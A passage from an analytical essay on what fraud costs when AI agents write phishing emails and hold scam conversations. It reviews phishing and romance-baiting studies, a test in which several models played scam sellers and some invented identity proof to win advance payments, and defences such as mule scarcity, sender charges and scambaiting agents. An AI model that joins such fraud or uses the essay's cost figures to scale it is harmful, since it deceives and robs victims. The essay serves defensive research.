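This objection doesn't affect the prediction of wider targeting, which follows from the slope formula. The formula doesn't depend on anything about Nigeria and requires only that fraudsters stop approaching people when the next one is no longer worth the cost. They don't have to calculate this, since trial and error would take them in the same direction.

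The prediction that fraudsters will tell more plausible stories is less certain, but the missing data matter less than they seem to. Herley needed to know which letter earns more after subtracting the cost of the conversations. When conversation costs almost nothing, the better letter is the one that gets more people to send money. Herley thought a less outlandish letter would almost certainly do that, and the critics' suggestion that other stories may succeed more often supports the same conclusion. If the critics are right that the absurd letters never earned much, believable ones were always the better choice, and cheap conversation increases their advantage.

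The two accounts differ on when the stories should improve. If scammers tell absurd stories because they lack the skill or money for better ones, the stories should improve as soon as a model can write them. If Herley is right, scammers who still have to answer the replies themselves should keep the absurd story and change it only when an agent takes over the conversation. Testing Herley's theory therefore requires knowing whether people or agents are answering the replies, as well as whether the letters have improved.

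## How much does an attempt cost when an AI agent does the work?

The examples so far have assumed that an AI agent can carry out an attempt for 2 cents. Since 2024, researchers have measured what it costs to have an agent look up a target and write the first email, or haggle with a buyer over a delivery fee. Others have tested whether an agent can keep up a friendship for a week. None of these studies covers a fraud from first contact to cash-out.

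### Research and a first email for 4 cents

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The researchers recruited the volunteers in and around universities with a $5 gift card and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each volunteer named a university and a field of work. The researchers split them at random into four groups of about 25 and counted how many clicked the link.

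The control group got an ordinary spam email, toned down until it passed the spam filters, and 12% clicked. In a second group, which got an email written by human experts, 54% clicked, the same share as in a third group that got fully automated emails. For the automated emails, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on it. The last group got emails made the same way, but a person could correct them before they went out, and 56% clicked. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

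To find out what this work would cost without AI, the researchers did it by hand for four people. The research took about 23 minutes per person and the writing about 10, for a total of about 34 minutes. The models did the same work for about 4 cents.

At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, 34 minutes of manual work costs almost $20, and the models cut that cost nearly 500-fold. The saving is much smaller for a fraudster who can hire people cheaply. At $2.25 an hour, the researchers' later estimate of the world average wage, the same work costs about $1.30, roughly 30 times as much as using the models.

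With groups this small, equal click rates don't establish that the AI was as good as the experts. A true rate from about 35% to 71% could easily have produced 54% in one group. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting error also turned the whole end of the message into a link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, the journal version of the study, that this difference may be due to chance.

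The experts also wrote only one email, an invitation to join research projects in various disciplines, and sent it to their whole group. It did as well as the individually researched emails, presumably because everyone on the list had some connection to a university. The researchers expect individual research to matter more when recipients have less in common, but they couldn't test that in this experiment.

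### Turning clicks into money

A phisher earns nothing from a click alone. Heiding and colleagues therefore calculate the conversion rate, p, by multiplying the click rate by q, the share of clicks that end with the phisher getting money. Their model has three other inputs.

- Each success brings in $136, an industry estimate. They deduct nothing for moving or laundering the money, so this is a generous value for G.
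- Each email costs about 14 cents (c). The models take 4 cents of this and web domains 1 cent, since a $1 domain lasts for about 100 emails before spam filters react. The other 9 cents pay for one minute of human time at the average Russian wage.
- Building the tool costs $16,120 (F), which is 260 hours of work at $62 an hour.

The tool has paid for itself once the number of people emailed, N, reaches

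N = F/(pG − c) = 16,120/(0.538 × q × 136 − 0.141)

where 0.538 is the unrounded click rate.

| Share of clicks that pay (q) | Conversion rate (p) | Gain per email, before fixed costs | Break-even audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1 in 310 | $0.30 | 54,123 |
| 2.35% | 1 in 79 | $1.58 | 10,213 |
| 7.9% | 1 in 24 | $5.64 | 2,859 |

The 2026 version uses the world average wage instead of the Russian one, which lowers the three audiences to 45,860, 9,878 and 2,832.

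Even in this "fully automated" case, most of the 14 cents pays for the minute of human attention. At the American wage, that minute costs 58 cents, which makes each email lose money at the lowest q.

The weak point is q, the share of clicks that lead to money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates for phishing, so they used the rates at which lawful businesses turn website visitors into customers. These range from 0.6% in real estate to 7.9% in food and beverages, with a median of 2.35% across industries. They acknowledge that the rate for phishing could be higher, because people who have fallen for one deception may be easier to deceive again, or lower, because people may notice that something is wrong when the page asks for a password. If fewer than about one click in 520 led to money, the emails would lose money on average, however large the audience.

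The control email offers a rough check on these inputs. With a 12% click rate, the median q and $136 per success, each copy would bring in about 37 cents, or $370,000 per million emails. Storm's pill spam grossed $7.90 per million. Phishing differs from selling pills, and the volunteers had signed up for the emails, which the researchers had made sure would be delivered. Even so, a gap of nearly 50,000 to one suggests that these inputs are far too high for emails to strangers.

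The control email still loses money in the published model because the researchers count 15 minutes of labour for every copy. They count 30 minutes for every copy of the experts' email, although the whole group received the same text. A phisher who sends one text to thousands of people spends almost no time on each. The paper's finding that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable therefore depends partly on comparing AI with a method a mass phisher would be unlikely to use.

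The model also omits the time it takes to turn a click into money, which Heiding and colleagues say probably makes their profit estimates too high.

### Later tests on university staff and older people

A much larger test produced much lower click rates. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its security training. They started with only email addresses. A program searched the web for each address, and language models turned the results into a profile and wrote an email.

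The click rate for these personalised emails was 10.0%. Emails that a researcher had personalised by hand reached 24.2%, though only 99 people received one. Generic emails got about 4%, whether a person or a model had written them. The university had warned its staff that an exercise was coming, which should have lowered all these rates. But it had also set its spam filter to let the messages through, which a real phisher can't expect.

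Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate. This probably overstates its effect, because the personalised emails went only to people with some public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, and about 6% of them clicked, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% by subgroup. Among comparable people, personalisation therefore raised the click rate by roughly two thirds. Having more information about a person didn't help. The people with the longest profiles clicked least, at 6.3%, compared with about 12% of the others.

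The emails personalised by hand took seven minutes each, five for research and two for writing, far less than the 34 in the earlier study. At $2.25 an hour, each email would cost 26 cents, or about $1.08 per click. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of the AI emails at 3 cents each, though their total of $150 for 3,310 people comes to 4.5 cents. The AI emails thus cost 30 to 45 cents per click. A practised worker on a very low wage would cost only two to four times as much per click as the AI.

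A click rate of 10% also changes the results of Heiding and colleagues' profit model. At the lowest q, each email now brings in 8 cents and costs 14 cents. At the median q, the phisher needs an audience of about 90,000, up from about 10,000.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer got one to three emails. Twelve of them (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails sent. According to Carrier Management (2025), the test used nine different emails, four of which drew no clicks.

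The volunteers knew they were taking part in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. No group received human-written emails, so the test cannot show whether AI made any difference. A click rate is also a poor substitute for a conversion rate, because a scam can fool someone and still earn nothing. One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, said in an interview that he had recently fallen for a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

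### Ten models sell free furniture

Squire counted simulated payments instead of clicks. Ten current models each played the seller of the free furniture in 120 chats, 30 with each of four types of buyer, from credulous to guarded. The same model also played the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 chats (61%), typically by the third turn. Running both sides of all 1,200 chats cost $18.12.

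| Model | Advance payments (120 chats) | From guarded buyers (30 chats) | Cost per chat, both sides (cents) | Cost per payment (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 19 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
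| Muse Spark Open | 58 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 0 | 2.8 | 13.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | – |

The costs for DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Nemotron are upper limits, because the bills for those models included some trial runs.

Grok was the only model that refused every time. Muse broke off to warn the buyer in 55 chats. Opus rarely refused, but in 88 chats it agreed to take no payment until the furniture arrived. Sonnet and GPT agreed to the same terms with almost every guarded buyer but took advance payments from nearly all the easier ones. Counting only refusals would therefore miss most cases where the buyer kept the money. The buyer still paid in advance in 133 of the 472 chats where the seller's reasoning or messages identified the deal as a possible scam.

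When the model went along with the sale, the three easier types of buyer paid in 87–92% of chats, compared with 21% for guarded buyers. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM took 46 of the 50 payments from guarded buyers by inventing the proof of identity these buyers wanted. Kimi gave a phone number to 16 guarded buyers, and all 16 paid. Real buyers could have called the number first, but the simulated buyers couldn't because nothing existed outside the chat.

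A fraudster can try several models and keep one that is both cheap and compliant, rather than accept the average of ten. Grok's 120 refusals then make no difference. DeepSeek's model took 104 advance payments at a total cost of at most 9 cents, including the buyer's side. If a chat costs a tenth of a cent and the fraudster keeps all of a $35 fee, one payment in 35,000 chats is enough to break even.

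Squire warns against comparing these success rates with those of real people. The buyers' instructions told them to want the furniture, said what would persuade them to pay, and mentioned that they were in a simulation. Because one model played both parts, a high rate could reflect a gullible buyer rather than a skilled seller. Every chat began with an interested buyer, so the $18.12 leaves out the cost of finding one.

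The costs are more informative than the success rates, but they apply to short chats. A model normally processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so the cost grows faster than the number of messages. Unless the history is shortened, a chat ten times as long could cost up to a hundred times as much, which at DeepSeek's price would still be only about 10 cents.

### A week of friendship

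In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks or months befriending or courting the victim and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested whether an agent could do the befriending.

Researchers told volunteers, recruited mainly through a university, that they would get to know two people over WhatsApp. The volunteers texted each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which kept daily summaries so that it didn't have to reread the whole conversation. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

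Of the 22 people who finished the week, ten (46%) installed the agent's app and four (18%) installed the human partner's. The volunteers also rated the agent higher on trust questionnaires, and most sent it far more messages than they sent the human partner.

Twenty-two people are too few to measure either rate well. The true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 65% for the agent and from 7% to 39% for the human partner. The evidence for a difference depends on how many people obeyed both. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the agent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If even one of them didn't, that figure rises to at least 7%.

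There are other explanations. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, with different reasons for installing each, and one request may have been more appealing. The human partners were people from the university who had six hours' training and did the texting as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues note that experienced scammers would probably do better.

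Installing a free app is also much easier than handing over savings, so 46% is not an estimate of how many people would invest. The study required volunteers to keep talking, whereas many real targets would never answer the first message. Still, an agent built on models now well out of date kept up a week-long friendship with people who believed it was human, and that result seems the hardest to explain away. Some had doubts at times, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 guessed correctly which one.

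Fifteen minutes a day for a week adds up to an hour and three quarters per target. A person's time would cost about $4 at $2.25 an hour, or about $60 at the average American wage. A worker who keeps several chats going at once costs less per chat.

### The price of a whole attempt

| Study | Work done by AI | Cost per attempt | Result counted | Main steps left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Research and one email | 4 cents for models, 14 cents in all | Click | Everything after the click |
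| Czybik and colleagues | Research and one email | 3 to 4.5 cents | Click | Spam filter, everything after the click |
| Squire | Short chat with an interested buyer | 0.1 to 4.1 cents, both sides | Simulated payment | Listing, account, real buyer, moving the money |
| Gressel and colleagues | A week of chat | Replaces 1¾ hours of human time | App installed | Finding the target, fake investment site, payment, laundering |

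None of these studies measured a conversion, so they say much more about c than about p.

At these prices, a fraud that needs research, an email and a short conversation costs roughly 5.4 cents per attempt. This assumes that the research, the email and the domain cost 5 cents per target, that one target in ten replies, and that each reply leads to a chat that costs 4 cents. If a success leaves the fraudster with $1,000, the fraud breaks even at one success in about 18,500 attempts. The 2 cents used in the earlier examples was a little low for an attempt with individual research and high for a short chat on a cheap model.

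At these prices the models may no longer be the largest expense. One minute of human checking per target adds between 4 and 58 cents, depending on the wage. Accounts can also cost more than the models. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers set up social media profiles with purchased identities for $70 to $100 each. If a platform closes such a profile after it has approached 1,000 people (an invented number), the profile adds 7 to 10 cents per attempt. Making the models free would then cut the fraudster's total cost by less than half.

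### What scam compounds automate

Criminal groups run most romance-baiting from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are trafficking victims. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficked, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, the researchers found that 87% contacted strangers and built up trust. These workers sent texts and followed scripts, so a language model could take over this kind of work. The other 13% managed the operation, ran the technology, laundered the money and talked victims into investing. The 87% figure comes from a single division and is a share of staff, not costs. People who work under threat of violence may account for a much smaller share of a compound's spending than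 of its staff.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies from the chat history, then copied the text into the conversation. This makes workers faster and lets them target victims who speak other languages, but a person still handles every message.

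Some groups had begun to go further by having models vary the opening message or letting one worker use AI to answer several victims at once. None of the insiders described a compound that had automated the whole friendship, let alone the whole scam. Once a victim trusts the scammer, a senior specialist takes over to get the money, and Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing that job.

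Other evidence also shows that criminals use AI. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists who documented cases of people abducted to scam compounds and forced to use language models on their targets. They also cite OpenAI's report that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks that were using its models. This evidence doesn't show how many frauds an agent conducts on its own.

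The insiders said cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for automated access to its models. This may well have been true, though it is surprising given Squire's prices. A captive worker costs the compound little more than food, lodging and guards, and handles dozens of conversations at once. Those conversations also last weeks or months rather than three turns.

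The comparison may be out of date, since the interviews ended in 2025. In Squire's test in November 2026, a thousand short chats on the cheapest model cost at most a dollar. A compound would still have to build the system and keep its accounts open, but the writing itself is unlikely to still be too expensive.

A fraudster also doesn't need an account with an AI company, because an open-weight model can run on a private machine. Insiders said managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, but that concern applies to a Chinese company's online service, not to a model run privately. Czybik and colleagues ran all their personalised phishing on private machines with open-weight models because they assumed a real attacker would want secrecy, though they first used GPT-4o to write made-up examples for training the models. Their costs were about the same as those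 of Heiding and colleagues, who used commercial services.

Lone fraudsters have no captive workers, so their alternative to an agent is their own time. At an hour and three quarters per target, one person can keep up only a few dozen week-long friendships at a time, even with no other work. An agent removes that limit, but somebody has to build it first. Heiding and colleagues estimate that even a tool that only researches people and sends emails takes 260 hours to build.

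## Which costs remain, and can they be raised?

An AI agent can write to a stranger and keep up the conversation for a few cents, but the fraudster still has to get the message delivered, receive the money and avoid arrest. Delivery adds to c, the cost per attempt. Receiving and laundering the money costs something only when an attempt succeeds, so it reduces G, the net gain. If G falls to zero, the fraud is unprofitable even when attempts are free.

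### Accounts to write from

Fraudsters use email domains, phone numbers and social media profiles to contact people, and lose these accounts when people complain. If an account costs R and a fraudster makes M attempts with it before a platform closes it, the account adds R/M to the cost of each attempt.

A new account costs very little. Many platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number, and SIM farms, which operate SIM cards in bulk, sell these confirmations. In December 2025 the University of Cambridge launched an index that tracks the daily prices of confirmations for more than 500 platforms. According to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*, the average price is 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for Instagram, 11 cents for LinkedIn and 12 cents for Amazon. Confirmations for WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the number, cost more. If an account lasts for 1,000 approaches,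 a 10-cent confirmation adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each.

An aged account is worth more to a fraudster because its history makes it look genuine. A $100 romance-baiting profile, at the top of the price range that Gressel and colleagues report, adds 10 cents per attempt if it lasts for 1,000 attempts, but $10 if it lasts for ten. At $10 per attempt and $1,000 per success, the fraudster needs one success in 100 to break even. A platform that closes bad accounts after ten attempts therefore raises the fraudster's cost per attempt far more than one that doubles the price of opening them.

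### Mule accounts limit what a fraudster can collect

Herley argues that thieves can easily steal bank passwords in bulk, but that a shortage of mules limits the business. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief needs a mule to accept a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly, for example by Western Union. A mule can do this once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. The shortage would explain why stolen bank logins reportedly sold for a fraction of a cent per dollar, since thieves who could empty every account would presumably have paid more.

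In business email compromise (BEC) the victim orders the payment, so the bank has less reason to be suspicious and a mule account may last longer. But the fraudster still can't collect more payments than the accounts can take. With A accounts that each take k payments, the profit condition becomes

profit = min(pN, kA) × G − cN − F

Suppose a fraudster has 50 accounts that can each take two payments. Each attempt costs 2 cents, one in 20,000 succeeds, and the fraudster gains $1,000 per success. Two million attempts would cost $40,000 and produce 100 payments, which is all the accounts can take, leaving $60,000 before fixed costs. Another million attempts would cost $20,000 and find 50 more people willing to pay, but the fraudster would have no account to receive their money.

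A fraudster who is short of mule accounts has reason to use them for the largest payments available. If an account survives only two payments, a $35 delivery fee isn't worth using one of them, so scams of that size need accounts that survive dozens. A shortage of mules should therefore protect people from small frauds more than it protects firms from large ones.

Fraudsters recruit many unwitting money mules through fake job offers and romance scams. Agents can hold those conversations too, which could ease the shortage of mules. Each recruit still needs an account at a bank that has checked somebody's identity. Reliable current prices for such accounts are scarce, partly because mules and launderers often take a share of the money rather than a fixed fee.

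The risk of arrest is even harder to price. Suppose a fraudster would pay $500,000 to avoid a conviction and has a 1% chance of one each year. The risk then costs the equivalent of $5,000 a year, or half a cent per attempt at a million attempts a year. But if the risk comes from victims, it grows with the number of successes, because every payment leaves a record and a possible witness. A one in 10,000 chance of conviction per success would cost the equivalent of $50 each time. Low-yield fraud probably carries less risk per victim than this, since few people go to the police over $35 and few police forces would investigate.

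### Three banks behind 95% of spam sales

Sellers of pills and counterfeit goods take card payments, so they need a merchant account at a bank instead of mules. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) examined everything such a seller needs and asked which part would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, followed them to the shops, and bought goods from each of the main sales programmes. For 76 purchases, they learned which bank had received the money.

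Only 13 banks appeared. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled more than 95% of the goods when shops are weighted by the amount of spam that advertised them. One Russian registrar supplied almost 40% of the domain names.

Concentration helps a defender only if the seller can't easily switch suppliers. A domain cost less than $1 in bulk, and the seller could switch to any of hundreds of registrars. Thousands of companies offered web hosting, from $30 a month. But a new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and payment processors held back part of the takings in case of problems. In the four months after the study, many programmes changed banks, but only one bank appeared that wasn't already in the study.

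Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers keep a blacklist of banks and refuse online payments to them for certain kinds of goods. A few test purchases would keep the list up to date, and the issuers could update it faster than a seller could find a new bank. Honest merchants who sold the same kinds of goods through those banks would also lose American customers.

Owners of drug and software brands soon tried a narrower approach, making test purchases to identify the merchant account and then complaining to the card network. A follow-up study, with 429 successful orders from 40 programmes, found that the accounts usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. In 33 of 48 cases the seller then reappeared at a different bank, in five at the same bank, and in ten no later purchase succeeded. Sellers stopped taking payments at nearly the same rate when accounts disappeared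 without a complaint (34 of 185, or 18%) as when they disappeared after one (ten of 48, or 21%). After a complaint, the seller therefore usually had to change banks, and sometimes lost the money the old bank had held back, which could exceed $1 million.

The campaign against counterfeit software did more. The brand owner pursued every programme and every replacement account. Six of the 16 sellers with a complaint against them took no further payments, compared with eight of the 44 without one. These are small numbers, but one programme told its affiliates that it was closing until it found a new bank, and a forum member reported that all the others had closed too.

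Some surviving sellers adapted by describing drugs as cosmetics or groceries in their card transactions, and others stopped selling the brands whose owners complained. According to a 2016 USENIX talk, shops selling counterfeit goods had come to depend on "bullet-proof" card processing, a service developed to resist such complaints.

Fraudsters who receive bank transfers are harder to pressure in this way. They can use an account at almost any bank, and the transfers don't go through a card network that could fine those banks. But they have to tell the victim where to send the money, so someone posing as a victim can find out which account to report.

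### More fraudsters, the same victims

A fraudster's costs also depend on what other fraudsters do, because they compete for the same victims. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio model this competition on open fishing grounds, where newcomers keep arriving until the average income is no higher than they could earn elsewhere. A fraudster who invents a cheaper method makes a profit until others copy it.

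A simple formula shows what this means for agents. Suppose that N attempts by all fraudsters together take

W × N/(N + N₀)

where W is the most they could ever take and N₀ is the number of attempts that would take half of it. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, because more of the people who would pay have already paid someone. The average attempt takes W/(N + N₀), and fraudsters keep arriving until this equals c. The number of attempts is then W/c − N₀, and the total takings are W − cN₀.

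Let W be $10 million and N₀ be 100,000, and ignore mule fees, so that the fraudsters' takings equal the victims' losses.

| Cost per attempt | Attempts | Total losses |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 499.9 million | $9.998 million |
| $0.22 | 45.4 million | $9.978 million |
| $1 | 9.9 million | $9.9 million |
| $20 | 400,000 | $8 million |
| $50 | 100,000 | $5 million |
| $100 | none | none |

When the cost of an attempt falls from $20 to 2 cents, attempts rise 1,250-fold but losses rise by only a quarter. Most of the extra attempts merely take victims from other fraudsters. A single gang that controlled the market at 2 cents an attempt would stop at about 7 million attempts, take $9.86 million and keep nearly all of it as profit.

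The same table shows why raising the cost of each attempt could do little to reduce losses. Adding a 20-cent charge to the 2-cent cost of each attempt would remove 91% of the attempts but only 0.2% of the losses. The charge might still be worthwhile because attempts also waste people's time. If each one wastes five seconds, 500 million attempts waste about 694,000 hours, worth $24 million at the average American wage, which is more than double what the fraudsters take.

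The small rise in losses depends heavily on N₀. At $20 per attempt, the fraudsters in the example were already taking 80% of the most they could take. If N₀ is 450,000 instead of 100,000, they make only 50,000 attempts at $20 and take $1 million. At 2 cents they take $9.99 million, so losses rise tenfold. The larger N₀ fits better with Herley's argument that human labour kept most people from being targeted.

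W probably isn't fixed either. Agents that speak every language and tell believable stories can reach people who would never have answered a crude letter. If W doubles to $20 million while the cost falls to 2 cents, losses rise from $8 million to almost $20 million, even with N₀ at 100,000.

Herley and Florêncio expect W to move the other way. In their model, the pool of money open to phishers refills slowly, and each stolen dollar can remove more than a dollar from it because victims become more careful with what they have left. Phishers can sustainably take only what flows back in. As their total effort increases, the sustainable takings rise and then fall, just as overfishing reduces a fishery's catch. Past the peak, cheaper phishing attracts more phishers and reduces the total they steal. Herley and Florêncio concluded in 2008 that phishing losses were probably falling.

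They considered the objection that phishing might not yet have reached the peak. They answered that newcomers would keep arriving as long as it was profitable, and that one survey had found that 66% of people had already received phishing emails. This answer is reasonable for mass email but much weaker for frauds that need research or a long conversation, since few people have ever encountered an expensive, personal attack. In their model, the market can settle before the peak if attempts are expensive enough. A fall in cost would then raise losses at first, and might reduce them only after most potential victims had learned to be careful.

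Total reported losses give no sign that fraudsters are running out of victims. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites US Federal Trade Commission figures showing that consumers' reported fraud losses rose from $12 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025. These figures cover all kinds of fraud and depend on how many victims report it, so they don't test the phishing model directly.

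High risk doesn't necessarily keep competitors away for long. Herley and Florêncio mention English privateers, who began making unusually large profits from robbing Spanish and French ships in 1625 because danger and poor information deterred others, but competition removed those profits within four years. Bad information can also keep people in a business that doesn't pay. Stories of easy money attract beginners, and experienced phishers can earn more by selling them tools than by phishing. Ready-made fraud agents could sell well for the same reason, whether or not they make money for the buyers.

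### Charging for every message

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed requiring a sender's computer to spend time solving a puzzle for each email. The recipient's mail program discards any email that arrives without the solution. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so the sender can't reuse a solution.

A suitable puzzle is fairly hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many at once doesn't reduce the work per puzzle. One of their examples uses a large prime number p. Given a number x, the sender must find a number y whose square leaves the remainder x after division by p. The recipient can check y with one multiplication, but finding y takes about as many multiplications as p has binary digits, or around 1,000 for a prime of the size they suggest. They imagine settings in which solving takes ten seconds and checking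 a hundredth of a second.

Dwork and Naor also tried to protect honest senders. A central authority and its trusted agents would hold a secret shortcut to the puzzle. An organisation with legitimate bulk mail, such as a call for conference papers, would pay a fee to have an agent solve its puzzles with the shortcut. Users would keep a list of frequent correspondents who could write to them without solving a puzzle.

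Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and they allowed another $1 for the spammer's wages. They thought advertisers could afford a tenth of a cent per email, so 2,000 emails a day would cover the $2. Each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to hold a computer to that number. Honest users sent about 60 emails a day per computer, not counting mailing lists. The limit is 33 times that, but spammers would buy fast machines, which would reduce the margin to a factor of eight.

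Spammers could also solve the puzzles on other people's computers. If they controlled a million hijacked machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take almost six minutes.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the email that about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent on one day. Between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers would have exceeded the daily limits. Hourly limits, which are more realistic because many people switch on a computer just before they send their email, would have obstructed 5–13%. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring proof of work for every message wasn't practical.

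AI agents make the problem worse, because each attempt by an agent already costs much more than a spam message. A charge of a tenth of a cent per message is 250 times what Storm's pill spam earned per message, but it adds only 5% to the cost of a 2-cent attempt. A fraud that earns $1,000 once in 20,000 attempts brings in an average of 5 cents per attempt, or 3 cents after costs, so it would take a charge of 3 cents to stop it. An honest person who sends 60 emails a day would then pay $657 a year. If the fraud succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, the charge would have to be 98 cents, and the same person would pay more than $21,000 a year.

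Exemptions lower the cost to honest people, but fraudsters can exploit them. A fraudster who takes over a supplier's mailbox inherits its place on the customer's list of frequent correspondents and can send a false invoice for free. Refundable deposits, which the recipient keeps only if the message is unwanted, would have a similar weakness, because a fraudster using a hijacked account would be spending its owner's money.

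### Registering senders and checking identities

Mail providers have set rules for bulk senders instead of charging per message. Since 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to its users to prove which domain the email comes from, make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing messages, and keep spam complaints low. Complying takes a large honest sender some technical work but adds almost nothing to the cost of each message. Small organisations fall below the threshold, but their mail can still fail to reach recipients if they set up their domains badly.

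These rules work better against mass email than against agents. A fraudster with 100 domains can send 20,000 emails a day, 200 from each, without reaching the threshold on any of them. Domain authentication doesn't help much either if the fraudster owns the domain. The August 2026 invoice fraudster had registered a lookalike domain for the purpose, and could have authenticated its email correctly.

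Registration requires senders to identify themselves before they send anything. American mobile networks require it of businesses that text from ordinary phone numbers, and Singapore requires organisations to register the names that appear as the sender of their texts. A flat fee costs small honest senders more per message than it costs fraudsters. If registration costs $20, a clinic that sends 500 reminders a year pays 4 cents per message in the first year, while a fraudster who sends 5,000 texts before the network blocks the number pays 0.4 cents. The fee is therefore a poor deterrent. The identity check matters more, if it forces the fraudster to risk arrest or buy a stolen identity for every new number.

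Platforms could ask every user for an identity document, not just a phone number. Fraudsters would then need something closer to a purchased identity, at $70–100, instead of a 10-cent phone confirmation, but the burden on honest users would be large. People without documents would lose access, people with good reasons to be anonymous would have to trust the platform, and thieves would have a new store of documents to steal. Some users would leave. When one pill seller began asking new customers for photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. People buying drugs illegally have more to hide than most, so this is an extreme case.

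An identity check could also apply to the agent, which would carry a credential naming the person or firm responsible for it. This would help a firm that wants to know whose purchasing agent it is dealing with. It would do little about an agent that pretends to be a human colleague, because a fraudster who runs an open-weight model on a private machine can leave the credential out. The check would work against such agents only if recipients refused every message without a credential, and then every honest person would need one too.

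### Agents that pose as victims

Scambaiters pretend to fall for a fraud to waste the fraudster's time or learn something useful. An agent can do this in thousands of conversations at once and report the mule accounts it finds to the banks. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models what happens when both the scammer and the scambaiter are agents.

In the model, the scammer builds trust, introduces the story, asks for money and finally reveals where to send it. After every reply, the scammer updates its estimate of the chance that the other party is a genuine victim. If that estimate is v, the new one is

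v × P(reply | victim) / [v × P(reply | victim) + (1 − v) × P(reply | baiter)]

Suppose the scammer thinks there is a 70% chance that the target is genuine, and then gets a reply that baiters give three times as often as victims. The estimate drops to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 3), or about 44%. If it falls far enough, the scammer ends the conversation before revealing an account.

The researchers based their model's structure on more than 2,600 real conversations between a scambaiting system and scammers, but chose many of the parameters themselves. In their starting case, 30% of the scammer's targets are baiters. Baiters obtain account details in 23% of their conversations, while 53% of real victims pay. The scammer begins to lose money when baiters make up somewhere between 55% and 60% of targets. The number of accounts exposed peaks when baiters make up about 45% of targets, because scammers who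 expect more baiters than that end conversations sooner.

The scammer can get better at spotting baiters, and baiters can get better at imitating victims. The share of baiting conversations that reveal an account falls as low as 2.4% if only the scammer improves and rises to 52% if only the baiters do. When both improve, the baiters have the advantage, because better detection helps little against replies that look genuine. In all these cases, the scammer's average earnings change much less than the share of conversations that reveal an account.

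The model also simulates whole campaigns, in which the scammer has 50 mule accounts and the defenders have 1,000 email identities. The scammer ran out of accounts first in every run. This result is partly built into the model, because the scammer starts with far fewer accounts than the defenders have identities and neither side can replace what it loses. One of the researchers works for Cybera, a company that does scambaiting.

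The break-even point of 55–60% depends on how much the scammer loses on each turn with a baiter. The model deducts 5 points per turn and awards 100 for a successful payment. That deduction might be reasonable for a person, but it is far too high for an agent. Suppose a payment brings $1,000 and a ten-turn conversation costs 10 cents. At the model's starting rates, an average conversation with a victim earns $534, so baiters would have to outnumber victims by more than 5,000 to one for wasted computing alone to make the fraud unprofitable.

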